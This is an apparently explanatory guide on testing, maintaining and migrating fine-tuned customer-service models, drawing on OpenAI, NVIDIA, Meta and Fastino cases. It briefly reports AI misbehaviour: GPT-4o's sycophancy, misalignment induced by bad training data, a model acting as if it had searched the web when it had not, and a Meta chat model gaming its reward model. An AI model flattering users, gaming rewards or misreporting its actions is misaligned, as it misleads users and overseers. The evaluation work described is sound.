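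Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't on the list of things to check. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were good and users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

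OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The insurer should likewise keep its last working model ready to use.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and describe known limitations even for small updates. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

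### A test procedure for a changed dataset

The insurer could begin with a small trial run on the same base model that it plans to release. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of their bad career advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all 5,900. Training on 1%, about 60 examples, did not. The insurer has only 1,250 reference responses, so 5% would be too few, and it should use around 300. However, the dataset in that study consisted entirely of bad advice. If only one in 100 of the insurer's responses promises payment, a sample of 300 will contain about three, and the trial may show nothing. The insurer should therefore test the final model even if the trial finds no problem.

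If the trial run reveals no problem, the insurer trains on the whole dataset and runs its regression tests. The 500 answers it bought for testing are a good start, as long as the questions stay out of the training data. If the model promises payment in none of the 500 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no such promise in 500 answers ($(1-0.006)^{500} \approx 0.05$). At 10,000 customer messages a month, that rate would produce about 60 such promises.

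The next step is to test the model's general safety and ability, both with and without the company template. These tests should check for behaviour that a claims handler would not think to list, such as flattery or advice on breaking the law.

The insurer should then compare the new model with the previous one on the same questions. Suppose the new model fails 14 questions that the old one passed and passes five that the old one failed. The other questions don't help to separate them. If the models were equally good, the chance of at least 14 of the 19 changes being for the worse would be:

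$$\sum_{k=14}^{19}\binom{19}{k}\frac{1}{2^{19}}\approx 0.032$$

That is enough reason to hold the release and read the 14 failures. Comparing overall scores, perhaps 94.0% against 95.8%, would make the decline look less important.

#### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests cover only the problems someone thought to test for. OpenAI has tried having a candidate model write the next answer in recent conversations, then checking that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviours whose real frequency changed by at least half after a release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

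The method's estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. For one behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, the estimate was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. An insurer that replays last month's messages should therefore connect the model to its real document search, after removing personal details.

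#### Deciding when to stop

The insurer should write its stopping rule before it sees any results. For example, it could block a release if even one test answer promises payment, or if the new model is clearly worse than the old one. A claims handler's objection should also hold the release until someone has collected examples and investigated. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers correctly suspected a problem with the GPT-4o update, but no rule required OpenAI to hold the release over their concerns when the numbers were good.

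### How test sets grow, and why failures go unfixed

Few companies have a procedure like this. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build products on language models. The practitioners' test sets were often informal collections. Some sorted questions by difficulty, and others focused on irrelevant requests or topics that could embarrass a client. The practitioners usually found new cases when colleagues or early users tried the product and something broke.

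Lee and Kahng built a tool that makes this more systematic. When a user finds a bad answer, the tool asks for a short reason, generates similar cases for the user to label, and adds them all to the test set. It then reruns the set after each change to the prompt. In a study with 16 people, participants built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions with this tool than with a simpler one. The study concerned prompts, but the same routine would suit fine-tuning data. If the assistant promised to pay for a new floor, the insurer would add the question that led to the promise, along with variants about carpets, ceilings and leaking boilers. Feedback from the assistant's users can also supply such cases, though clicks need checking before they are used as labels.

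Teams that find failures can't always fix them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, most of whom used models through a vendor's interface. Many collected test results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure. Larger companies also have trouble with testing. In a Microsoft survey cited in the paper, only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

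The insurer can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time. Suppose the new assistant promises payment for a burst pipe. If it stops doing so when someone supplies the correct policy passage by hand, the search is the likely cause. If the old model makes the same promise with the same prompt and passage, the new data probably isn't the cause. Handlers should look through the new training examples only if the old model answers correctly under identical conditions. To make these comparisons, the insurer has to save the prompt, the retrieved passages and the model version with every test answer.

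### Whether full retesting costs too much

A team that corrects a few labels every week may object that it can't repeat this whole process each time. Training on a dataset of the insurer's size costs only a few dollars, and the main expense is reading the answers. If handlers spend three minutes on each of 500 test answers, at 80 cents a minute, one round costs $1,200.

A judge model can do most of the grading. Handlers could read only the answers where the old and new models get different verdicts, plus a random sample to catch the judge's mistakes. If that comes to 110 answers, the round costs $264. The insurer could do this for weekly corrections and save the full reading for releases.

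Some signals take less effort to get, but they are less dependable. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before ordinary tests found any misalignment. A company that fine-tunes through a vendor can't measure this feature because it lacks access to the model's internal activity. Nadaf could forecast part of a model's drift from the first training step, but the forecast mostly reflected how easily answers to each question shifted under any training. After 375 steps, the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the one trained on the teaching set.

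These savings don't justify skipping the full test before a release. OpenAI had tested the changes in its April update separately and expected the update to be fairly subtle. If the insurer makes ten small corrections and tests each one alone, it still has to test the model that contains all ten.

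## How NVIDIA kept an internal assistant's data current

A dataset that passes every test before a release can still go out of date. Customers ask about new things, the company renames its departments, and answers that were correct last year become wrong. Engineers call this drift. Many companies hope to manage it with a data flywheel, a loop in which people's use of a product supplies the data for improving it.

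NVIDIA built a data flywheel for NVInfo, a chatbot that answers its employees' questions about benefits, IT, company finances and the cafeteria menu. More than 30,000 people can use the chatbot, and about 800 do in a typical week, asking roughly 2,000 questions. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) describes how employees' complaints led to new training data and gives enough numbers for a reader to check most of the claims.

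### Two complaints and their causes

A language model called the router sends each question to one of several "experts", each with its own documents. Another model rewrites the question as search terms. The system then finds passages, ranks them, and writes an answer that cites them.

One employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has. The router sent the question to the holidays expert, which has the calendar of public holidays, but the answer was in the company's policies. NVInfo replied that it didn't have enough information. Another employee asked about the "RESS planning team". RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services, but the rewriting model expanded it to "Resource Planning", and the search failed.

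Both employees saw a useless answer, and a thumbs-down alone doesn't show which fault was responsible. NVInfo therefore logs the chosen expert, the rewritten question and the retrieved passages with each answer.

### From thumbs-down to diagnosis

In three months the team collected 729 thumbs-up ratings and 495 thumbs-down. At 2,000 questions a week, that is about one rating for every 21 questions. The paper describes these as ratings from ordinary use. But in a talk, *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM* (Arunagiri, 2025), Sylendran Arunagiri of NVIDIA said the team had sent employees a form asking them to submit some queries and report whether the answers were useful. Questions people make up for a form may differ from those they ask when they need an answer.

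A judge model read the 495 complaints and flagged 140 as routing errors. Subject experts then checked these and confirmed 32. No judge model was available for errors in rewriting, so people read 250 of the complaints, mostly about intranet pages, and found 10 such errors.

The paper's summary of errors gives slightly different counts of 26 routing errors and an estimated 16 rewriting errors, which together make up 8.5% of all complaints. With the other figures (32 of 495, and 10 of 250), the share would be about 10.5%. Around nine in ten complaints had some other cause, which the paper doesn't break down, although Shukla and colleagues call routing and rewriting errors the dominant failures. A longer preprint, *Adaptive Data Flywheel* by Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), acknowledges that the search, ranking and answer-writing steps need more work. The team may have started with routing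 and rewriting because fine-tuning could fix them. That is a reasonable way to choose a first project, but fixing those errors wouldn't remove most of the complaints.

### What the judge's 77% could mean

The paper reports that the judge accurately detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%". That is hard to square with its own counts:

$$\frac{32}{140}=22.9\%\ \text{real errors},\qquad \frac{108}{140}=77.1\%\ \text{false alarms}$$

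Most likely, someone reported the share of false alarms as the share of hits. Two other readings are more charitable. The first is that 77% is the share of all routing errors that the judge caught, but then there must have been about 42 errors, ten more than the team reports finding.

The second is that 77% is the judge's accuracy over all 495 complaints. If the judge missed no errors, it was right about the 32 errors and the 355 complaints it didn't flag, or 78% of the total. But a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 463 of the 495, or 94%.

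The judge was still useful, because it cut the experts' reading from 495 cases to 140. The paper doesn't mention anyone checking a sample of the other 355 for routing errors, so the number of errors the judge missed is unknown.

The judge's prompt may also have contained a wrong label. One of its worked examples asks who heads a department called "wwfo". The 2025 preprint labels the finance expert as the correct choice for this question, but the 2026 version labels the expert on people as correct. Both versions report 140 flags, so it isn't clear which prompt the judge used. An insurer that grades answers with a judge should review the examples in the judge's prompt as carefully as any training data, since one mistake there can affect every verdict.

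### A smaller router

The team added the 32 corrected routes to 729 other examples and removed duplicates, which left 685. They used 60% to fine-tune smaller models with LoRA and kept 40%, about 274 questions, for testing.

| Router | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuning | 86% | 0.08 s |
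| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |

The rise from 14% to 96% overstates the effect of fine-tuning. According to Arunagiri's slides, the team had written the prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model, and it might not suit the smaller one. Prompt-tuning alone brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 86%, so ten percentage points is a fairer estimate of the gain from fine-tuning.

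For a score of 96% on 274 questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96\times0.04}{274}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points either way. The two smallest models got only five or six more questions wrong than the 8-billion one, so this test can't show that they are worse.

#### Where the other 729 labels came from

There were 729 other examples, exactly the number of thumbs-up ratings, so the team probably took the questions whose answers employees had liked and treated the old router's choice as correct. If so, the old router was right on all 729 by definition and wrong on the 32 corrections, or 729 out of 761 (95.8%). Its 96% accuracy would then largely reflect how the team built the dataset.

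The fine-tuned router's score would be hard to interpret too, because a router that copied the old one exactly, mistakes included, would still score 95%. About 13 of the 32 corrections should have been in the test set, and such a router would get the other 261 questions right. The paper shows that the new router handles the question about Canadian vacation days, but it doesn't give a separate score for the corrected cases, which would have been the best evidence that the errors were fixed.

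*Agentic Routing* (2026), which discusses training routers on their own logs, calls an earlier router's choice "weak evidence, not a gold label". A thumbs-up strengthens that evidence slightly, since a good answer usually means the question went to a suitable expert, but it doesn't show that another expert would have done worse.

#### What employees gained

The new router cut the routing delay by about 70%, but that saves only 0.18 seconds on an answer that takes about 12 seconds, so few employees would notice. According to NVIDIA, the router also needs one graphics processor instead of two, which matters more to whoever pays for the hardware. That is a good reason to replace a model. The small test set is enough to show that routing didn't get much worse, but it is weak evidence that routing got better.

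### Five thousand examples from four

The team had only 10 rewriting errors to learn from. In one, an employee in the Netherlands asked when payday was, and the model searched for pay dates in the United States. The team corrected the search terms by hand and chose four of the corrected cases as examples for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. They gave it pages from the company intranet and had it write questions about them and suitable search terms for each question. This produced about 5,000 synthetic examples. The team used 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing.

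The old 70-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on the test and the fine-tuned 8-billion one scored 77.5%. On 500 questions, that is a difference of 18 or 19. Treating the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.738\times0.262}{500}+\frac{0.775\times0.225}{500}}\approx 0.053$$

The gain of 3.7 points, plus or minus 5.3, could therefore be due to chance. Both models presumably answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would require knowing how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong.

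The bigger problem is that the test questions came from the same generator as the training data. The fine-tuned model, unlike the old one, was trained on 4,000 examples in that style. The test measures how well a model reproduces the generator's search terms, which may not find the right page. A more useful test would run both models' search terms and count how often each set returns the correct document. The team could have done this with the 10 real complaints and their corrections, leaving out the four used as examples.

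Synthetic data can also go out of date. The generator was instructed to add the current or next year to searches for upcoming events, and the example used 2024 and 2025. A model trained on such examples may keep adding 2024 to searches after that year. A company can avoid this by having ordinary software insert the date when a question arrives, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

### Release without a before-and-after count

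NVIDIA released the new models in stages. Shukla and colleagues recommend starting with a small group of users, monitoring accuracy, response time and feedback, and being able to return to the previous version. Arunagiri writes that a person has to approve each model before it goes live.

The team also keeps a regression set of about 300 questions, with correct answers and the sources that NVInfo should cite. Before the repairs, a judge model gave NVInfo's answers 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. The paper doesn't report the score after the repairs, or whether thumbs-down ratings became rarer. It does report that two components did about as well as before or slightly better on their own tests, and that two sample questions now get good answers. It describes only one round of repairs, so it can't show whether the loop keeps up with drift over several rounds.

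NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in the project. In a profile of one of its engineers, NVIDIA calls the intranet assistant a proving ground for ideas that customers can get through NeMo, its toolkit for building such systems. It also offered outside developers a template, *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels*, but has since deprecated it.

### Why there was so little data

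Most employees never rated an answer. Shukla and colleagues say that unhappy users are more likely to respond, so the 40% share of negative ratings shouldn't be read as a failure rate. Many ratings came without a reason, and some of the reasons given were wrong because users can't see which component failed. The team also tracked people who asked again or abandoned a session. These signals require no effort from users, but someone who abandons a session may have already found the answer.

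Company privacy rules also limited the team, which could not store complete pairs of questions and answers and had to remove personal information from what it kept. Yet the paper lists both the question and the answer among the items the logging system records. Perhaps the system removes details or deletes records quickly, but the paper doesn't explain.

Manual review was slow. The preprint calls it unworkable at scale, and the team checked only 250 complaints for rewriting errors. Even at ten minutes each, one person could have reviewed all 495 in about 82 hours, spread over three months. That seems worth the time, because the system had only a few dozen real corrections in total.

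The insurer could afford it too. If its customers rated messages as often and as critically as NVIDIA's employees did, its 10,000 monthly messages would produce about 190 complaints. A first reading of these, at three minutes each and 80 cents a minute, would cost roughly $460. Reading 200 unrated conversations chosen at random would cost another $480 and would catch mistakes that customers don't recognise, such as a false promise of payment.

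### Meta's CharacterFlywheel and the pull of engagement

Meta has far more feedback than NVIDIA. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch. For each version, the team filtered recent conversations for privacy and safety, had annotators compare possible answers, trained reward models on the comparisons, and trained the chat model.

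Their results include a rare measurement of drift. The table shows how often reward models agreed with annotators on four successive batches of comparisons from late 2024.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
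| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on batches it had trained on but not much better than guessing on the next one, about a month later. The chat model and the product were changing too, so annotators were comparing different kinds of answers, and changing tastes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fresh prompts also helped in a live test, where people chatted 10.6% more with a model trained on conversations with the latest version than with one trained on conversations with earlier versions.

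Meta judged its models by engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in a test week when a user was active, averaged across users. Depth is the average amount of activity among active users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth can rise just because light users leave, so it means little without breadth.

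Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but depth fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learned to raise its reward score more than to satisfy users. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Nie and colleagues don't train directly on thumbs-up clicks, because people tend not to click when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and often click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments. A reward model trained on the clicks therefore favours long answers and flattery, as OpenAI suspected after its GPT-4o update. Meta uses predicted clicks only to help choose among candidate answers for SFT.

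Some of the changes clearly served users: needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. But the main objective was to make people chat more, and the paper doesn't measure whether they were better off for it. Time spent may be a tolerable stand-in for enjoyment in entertainment, but it would be a bad target for the insurer, because a customer with a flooded kitchen who sends ten messages has probably had worse service than one who sends two.

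### Pioneer Agent and taking data back out

Adding examples can also make a model worse. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fastino Labs system that repairs small models automatically and undoes additions that don't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorts a deployed model's failures by cause, then builds a training set from corrected failures, similar cases with a different correct answer, and a sample of the old training data. By default, the system accepts a new model only if it gets at least 96% of the failures right and fails no more than two checks that the old model passed.

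In one trial, a small model sorted 2,999 requests from CLINC150, a public dataset, into 30 types and got 453 wrong. For instance, it tended to label questions about flight status as questions about the time, because both often begin with "how long". Pioneer Agent trained a new model on 1,254 examples. The new model fixed 450 of the failures and kept 197 of 198 earlier successes. Pioneer Agent then added 17 examples aimed at two of the remaining failures. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, about four cases, and Pioneer Agent went back to the previous dataset. A drop that small could have been luck, but the extra examples had shown no benefit.

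Pioneer Agent always retrains from the original base model, so each version's behaviour depends on one dataset and not on earlier rounds of training. This makes it simple to go back to an earlier version. The trial took an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

The headline improvement, from 84.9% to 99.3%, compares accuracy on all 2,999 requests with accuracy on only the 453 failures. Corrected failures also went into the training data, so the second figure mainly shows that the model learned the answers it was given.

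The abstract also claims that naive retraining, which uses all the new data without filtering, "degrades by up to 43 points". That figure is the final gap between naive retraining and Pioneer Agent on a trivia test, where naive retraining lost less than one point. In a fairer comparison on maths problems, where every example had a correct label, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2% and training on clean data alone scored 71.2%. With 572 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

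Pioneer Agent optimises for correct answers to a defined task, which is closer to what a user wants than time spent chatting. But this objective is only as good as the labels. One of the three remaining failures was "tell me about today weather", which the dataset labels as a question about how long a replacement card takes. The system identified this as a labelling error and didn't try to teach the model that label.

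When the insurer's policy changes to let the assistant approve small claims, a model that follows the new policy will fail every old check that expects a referral to a handler. Under Pioneer Agent's limit of two failures on earlier successes, the system would reject the correct model and keep the outdated one. The insurer therefore has to update its regression tests before it retrains.

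## What happens to the data when OpenAI withdraws fine-tuning

Pioneer Agent always retrains from the original base model, which works only while a company still has access to that model. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI are about to lose access, because OpenAI is retiring the base models and ending self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers upload their own data and start training jobs themselves. They still have their data, but they can't use all of it with a different model.

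### The timeline

The dates in this table come from OpenAI. Those for the October closures and the testing tools are from *Deprecations*, its list of services due to close.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days can't train another |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano close |
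| 31 October 2026 | Tests stored with OpenAI become read-only |
| 30 November 2026 | The hosted testing tools and stored prompts close |
| 6 January 2027, later moved to 15 December 2026 | No customer can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions close, along with every model fine-tuned from them |

Under the original dates, a customer who trained a model on 5 January could have used it for nine days. Checking 500 test answers at three minutes each would have taken 25 hours, or more than three working days. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December, quotes a notice from OpenAI, which has since brought the training cutoff forward to 15 December. A model trained on that day will run for about a month.

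OpenAI gave customers only three months' notice of the January shutdown, announcing the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October. It promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI cited neither concern in its list. In May, GPT-4.1 had no closing date. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer expected six months' notice and another asked whether the money spent on training would be wasted.

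OpenAI added to the confusion in its May announcement by promising that fine-tuned models would run until their base model was "deprecated". Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models actually run until the base model is shut down. But OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced the model's retirement, even if the model still works, so under a literal reading the fine-tuned models should have stopped in October.

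The testing tools were due to close six weeks before the models. Customers who had followed OpenAI's advice to write tests first, and had stored them on its platform, had to move those tests just when they needed them to choose a replacement model. OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. The insurer should also run its test questions through the old model before 14 January and save the answers, so that it can compare them with a new model's answers later.

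### What the insurer can take with it

| Item | Use with a new base model |
|---|---|
| Written policy and labelling instructions | Unchanged |
| Test questions | Unchanged, if the insurer has its own copy |
| Prompts | A starting point that needs testing again |
| Reference responses | Mostly reusable |
| Preference pairs | The labels still hold, but the answers may be unlike the new model's |
| Scores from a judge model | Hard to compare with new scores if the judge is retired too |
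| Adapter | Doesn't fit different weights |

Reference responses are easy to move to another service because they are ordinary text that people have approved. OpenAI takes them as a file with one example per line, which another service can read after minor conversion. A claims handler's answer about a burst pipe remains correct when the model changes. The insurer should move the version record with the file so that it knows which policy each response follows.

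If the insurer also uses GPT-4.1 as the judge that grades answers, it will lose the judge on the same day as the assistant. A change in the pass rate could then come from the new assistant or the new judge. The insurer should have the old and new judges grade the same saved answers while both are available.

#### Why an adapter doesn't fit another model

Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models with LoRA, the method that trains small extra matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, the fine-tuned model uses:

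$$W'=W+BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the two thin matrices that make up the adapter. Their product must be the same size as $W$, so it can't be added to a new model's matrices if they are larger or smaller.

Even when the sizes match, the numbers may mean something else. In a highly simplified example, suppose a model has two internal units. The first activates when a customer asks about payment and the second when a customer complains. The weights from these units to the phrase "we will pay" are (2, 0), so a question about payment gives the phrase a score of 2. Fine-tuning produces an adapter of (−3, 0), which lowers the score to −1.

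A new model does the same job with its units in the opposite order, so its weights are (0, 2). Applying the old adapter changes them to (−3, 2). A question about payment now activates the second unit, so the phrase still scores 2, and the adapter changes only how the model responds to complaints.

Real models have thousands of units in each layer, and nothing makes two separately trained models arrange them in the same way. An adapter is more likely to work on a lightly updated version of its original model, but the insurer would still have to test the result as if it were new.

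OpenAI's customers can't try this anyway, because the weights stay with OpenAI. When a training job finishes, customers get an identifier for calling the model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI recommended moving to GPT-5.4 nano without any fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 nano shuts down on 1 April 2027, so a customer who followed that advice in October will have to move again just over five months later.

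#### Why old preference pairs lose value

A label on a preference pair stays correct as long as the labelling policy doesn't change, but the pair may be less useful for training a new model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the new model may never write anything like either.

The insurer's Answer B, "Good news! Your policy pays for burst pipes, so go ahead and order the new floor", has about 20 tokens. In the earlier example, the reference model gave it a log-probability of −25, an average of about 29% per token. Suppose the new model gives it −90, or about 1% per token. If training lowers that to −97 and raises Answer A's log-probability by 3, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, as before. But training has only made the new model less likely to write a sentence it would hardly ever have written. The new model might make the same mistake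 in different words, such as "Damage like this is normally covered, so you should be fine". Training on the old pair may make that answer less likely too, but the loss doesn't require it.

Experiments suggest that old preference pairs are still useful. Djuhera and colleagues compared five open preference datasets, and all five improved both Llama and Qwen, though by different amounts.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, also from 2025, compared fixed pairs with pairs sampled from the model being trained. The model's own answers were about three times as effective as the fixed ones for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The study's explanation is that models benefit from varied answers early in alignment, and later from good answers close to their own. If that is right, old pairs are least useful to a company that moves to a strong, recent model.

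Fine-tuning data can harm a model that already writes better answers than the data contains, as HH-RLHF did to the model that Cho and colleagues trained. A company that moves from GPT-4o mini to a much newer model could easily have the same problem.

### Where a company can still fine-tune

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Foundry, and keeps fine-tuned versions running for longer. In 2025, Microsoft explained that not every customer could retrain and evaluate a model in the few months before GPT-4o's retirement. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft post, gives 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Existing customers could keep training these models until at least "2026-09-31", presumably the end of September. New customers had to start by 31 March 2026, so the option closed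 to them before OpenAI announced its withdrawal of fine-tuning.

GPT-4.1 lasts longer. In June 2026, Microsoft listed training as available until at least 14 April 2027 and the fine-tuned models as usable until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown. The insurer would have to upload its data and train again because it has no weights to transfer. It should ask whether new customers qualify and whether the dates are firm, since davevoutila's table in February allowed a full year of use after GPT-4.1 training ended, while the June dates allow six months.

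OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but only "in some cases" and through its sales team, so a small insurer shouldn't count on it.

Other vendors still offer fine-tuning of their own models, including Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The insurer wouldn't have to run its own hardware, but the vendor would still decide when to retire the base model, and the insurer would probably face the same migration again in a year or two.

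Only an open-weight model avoids this. The insurer can download the base model, keep it with the adapter and run both for as long as it likes. It can also retrain from the same starting point after a policy change. But it has to pay for hardware, install security updates and keep someone on hand who can fix the system. At the $1.75 an hour that Raghavendra and colleagues gave for renting a graphics processor, running one all month costs about $1,260. With 10,000 messages a month, that is about 13 cents per message, excluding salaries.

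With an open-weight model, nobody forces the insurer to switch, so it might keep a 2026 model until 2030 and miss improvements that would have made some of its training data unnecessary.

### Moving the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer has a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, 1,250 reference responses, 3,750 preference pairs and 500 test questions. The results below are invented, but the costs use the same rates as the earlier budget, which allows three minutes to review an answer or compare a pair, at 80 cents a minute.

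#### Prompting alone

OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Digital Matters warns that the model may behave differently because it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The insurer writes its policy into the prompt and tries GPT-6 Luna on 250 recent customer messages, with personal details removed. It does the same with an open-weight model, in case it has to fine-tune. It saves the 500 test questions for later, because adjusting the prompt to fit them would make the score misleadingly high.

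Handlers read the open-weight model's answers and find 24 failures. Eleven answers omit the closing line, seven use everyday words instead of the insurer's terms, and six imply that the insurer will pay. A clearer prompt fixes all but one of the first two kinds, but none of the six that imply payment. At that rate of 2.4%, the assistant would imply that the insurer will pay about 240 times a month.

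If GPT-6 Luna made no such promises, the insurer would only need to run the 500 tests on it. It would keep its policy, prompts and tests, and store the training data in case a later model needed it. Here we assume that GPT-6 Luna does no better, so the insurer continues with the open-weight model.

#### Choosing which examples to keep

GPT-4.1 mini learned many things from the old reference responses that the new model can do without fine-tuning. To find out which, the insurer has the new model answer all 1,250 training questions with the improved prompt. A judge model passes 1,100 of the answers. The other 150 questions cover what the new model still needs to learn. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* likewise advises collecting examples that target the remaining problems.

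Nearly all of those 150 might be cases where the right answer is to refer the customer to a handler. An assistant trained only on them could learn to refer every question, even one about how to upload a photograph. So the insurer adds 150 of the easy examples, chosen at random across all types of claim. Having handlers review all 300 against the current policy costs $720.

OpenAI's SFT guide suggests starting with 50 good examples and rethinking the task or the prompt if fine-tuning on them makes no difference. The insurer can run this test with the first 50 examples it reviews, before it pays for the rest.

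#### Labelling the new model's own answers

The insurer also needs preference pairs that contain the new model's mistakes. If handlers compared two of its answers to each of 500 random questions, the work would take 1,500 minutes and cost $1,200. At a failure rate of 2.4%, only about 24 of the 1,000 answers would contain a promise.

A cheaper method is to have the model write four answers to each of 2,000 questions and have a judge model flag the ones that contain promises. About 192 of those 8,000 answers should contain one. Handlers confirm the flagged answers for about $460, and the insurer pairs each confirmed answer with an acceptable answer to the same question. If three quarters of the judge's flags were false alarms, as with NVIDIA's routing judge, handlers would have to read about 800 answers, for roughly $2,000.

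The insurer can leave out most of the old pairs, except those about rare claims, such as subsidence, for which it may have nothing better. With an open-weight model, it can also check the probability the new model assigns to each old answer and keep the pairs that resemble the model's own output.

#### Retraining and comparing

The insurer fine-tunes the new model with SFT on the 300 responses and DPO on the new pairs, then runs the 500 test questions on the model with and without fine-tuning. Reading both sets of answers costs $2,400. If fine-tuning fixes 13 failures and causes four new ones, none of them a promise of payment, the net gain is nine answers in 500, or about 180 customer messages a month. If fine-tuning made no real difference, at least 13 of the 17 changes would be improvements only about 2.5% of the time.

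The insurer then compares both with the saved answers from GPT-4.1 mini. The new model should be at least as good as the one customers have been using, and an improvement over its untrained version doesn't guarantee that.

| Work by claims handlers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Read 250 answers from the prompted model | $600 |
| Review 300 reference responses | $720 |
| Confirm 192 promises of payment | $460 |
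| Read two sets of 500 test answers | $2,400 |
| Total | $4,180 |

That is about a seventh of the $30,900 the original data cost. Reading GPT-6 Luna's 250 answers would add $600, and false alarms could add about $1,500 more. Even then, an insurer with good records would pay far less for the second model than for the first. An insurer that had kept only the fine-tuned model's identifier would have to buy everything again.

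### Whether companies still need fine-tuning

OpenAI attributes the withdrawal to improvements in its models. In the email that Sawers quotes, it told developers that prompting is now cheaper and faster and that it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, made a similar argument on LinkedIn, saying that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with good prompts, tools and quality control.

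NVIDIA's employee chatbot supports part of this. Its small fine-tuned router was no more accurate than the large untuned one, but it was faster and cheaper to run. The savings would matter to a company handling millions of messages, but might not to one with little traffic.

The opposing view is that customers are losing control over behaviour that prompts can't reliably produce. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, another forum thread, a developer who builds fictional characters on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 writes that prompting and document search aren't enough for a consistent personality. AliciaFrame (2025), writing for Microsoft, describes a case closer to the insurer's, in which Decagon AI fine-tuned GPT-4o mini for customer-service agents and got better accuracy and much shorter delays. Neither account is strong evidence, because the developer gives no test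 results and Microsoft was advertising its own fine-tuning service. Both also concern models that are now old, so a 2026 model might manage either task with a prompt.

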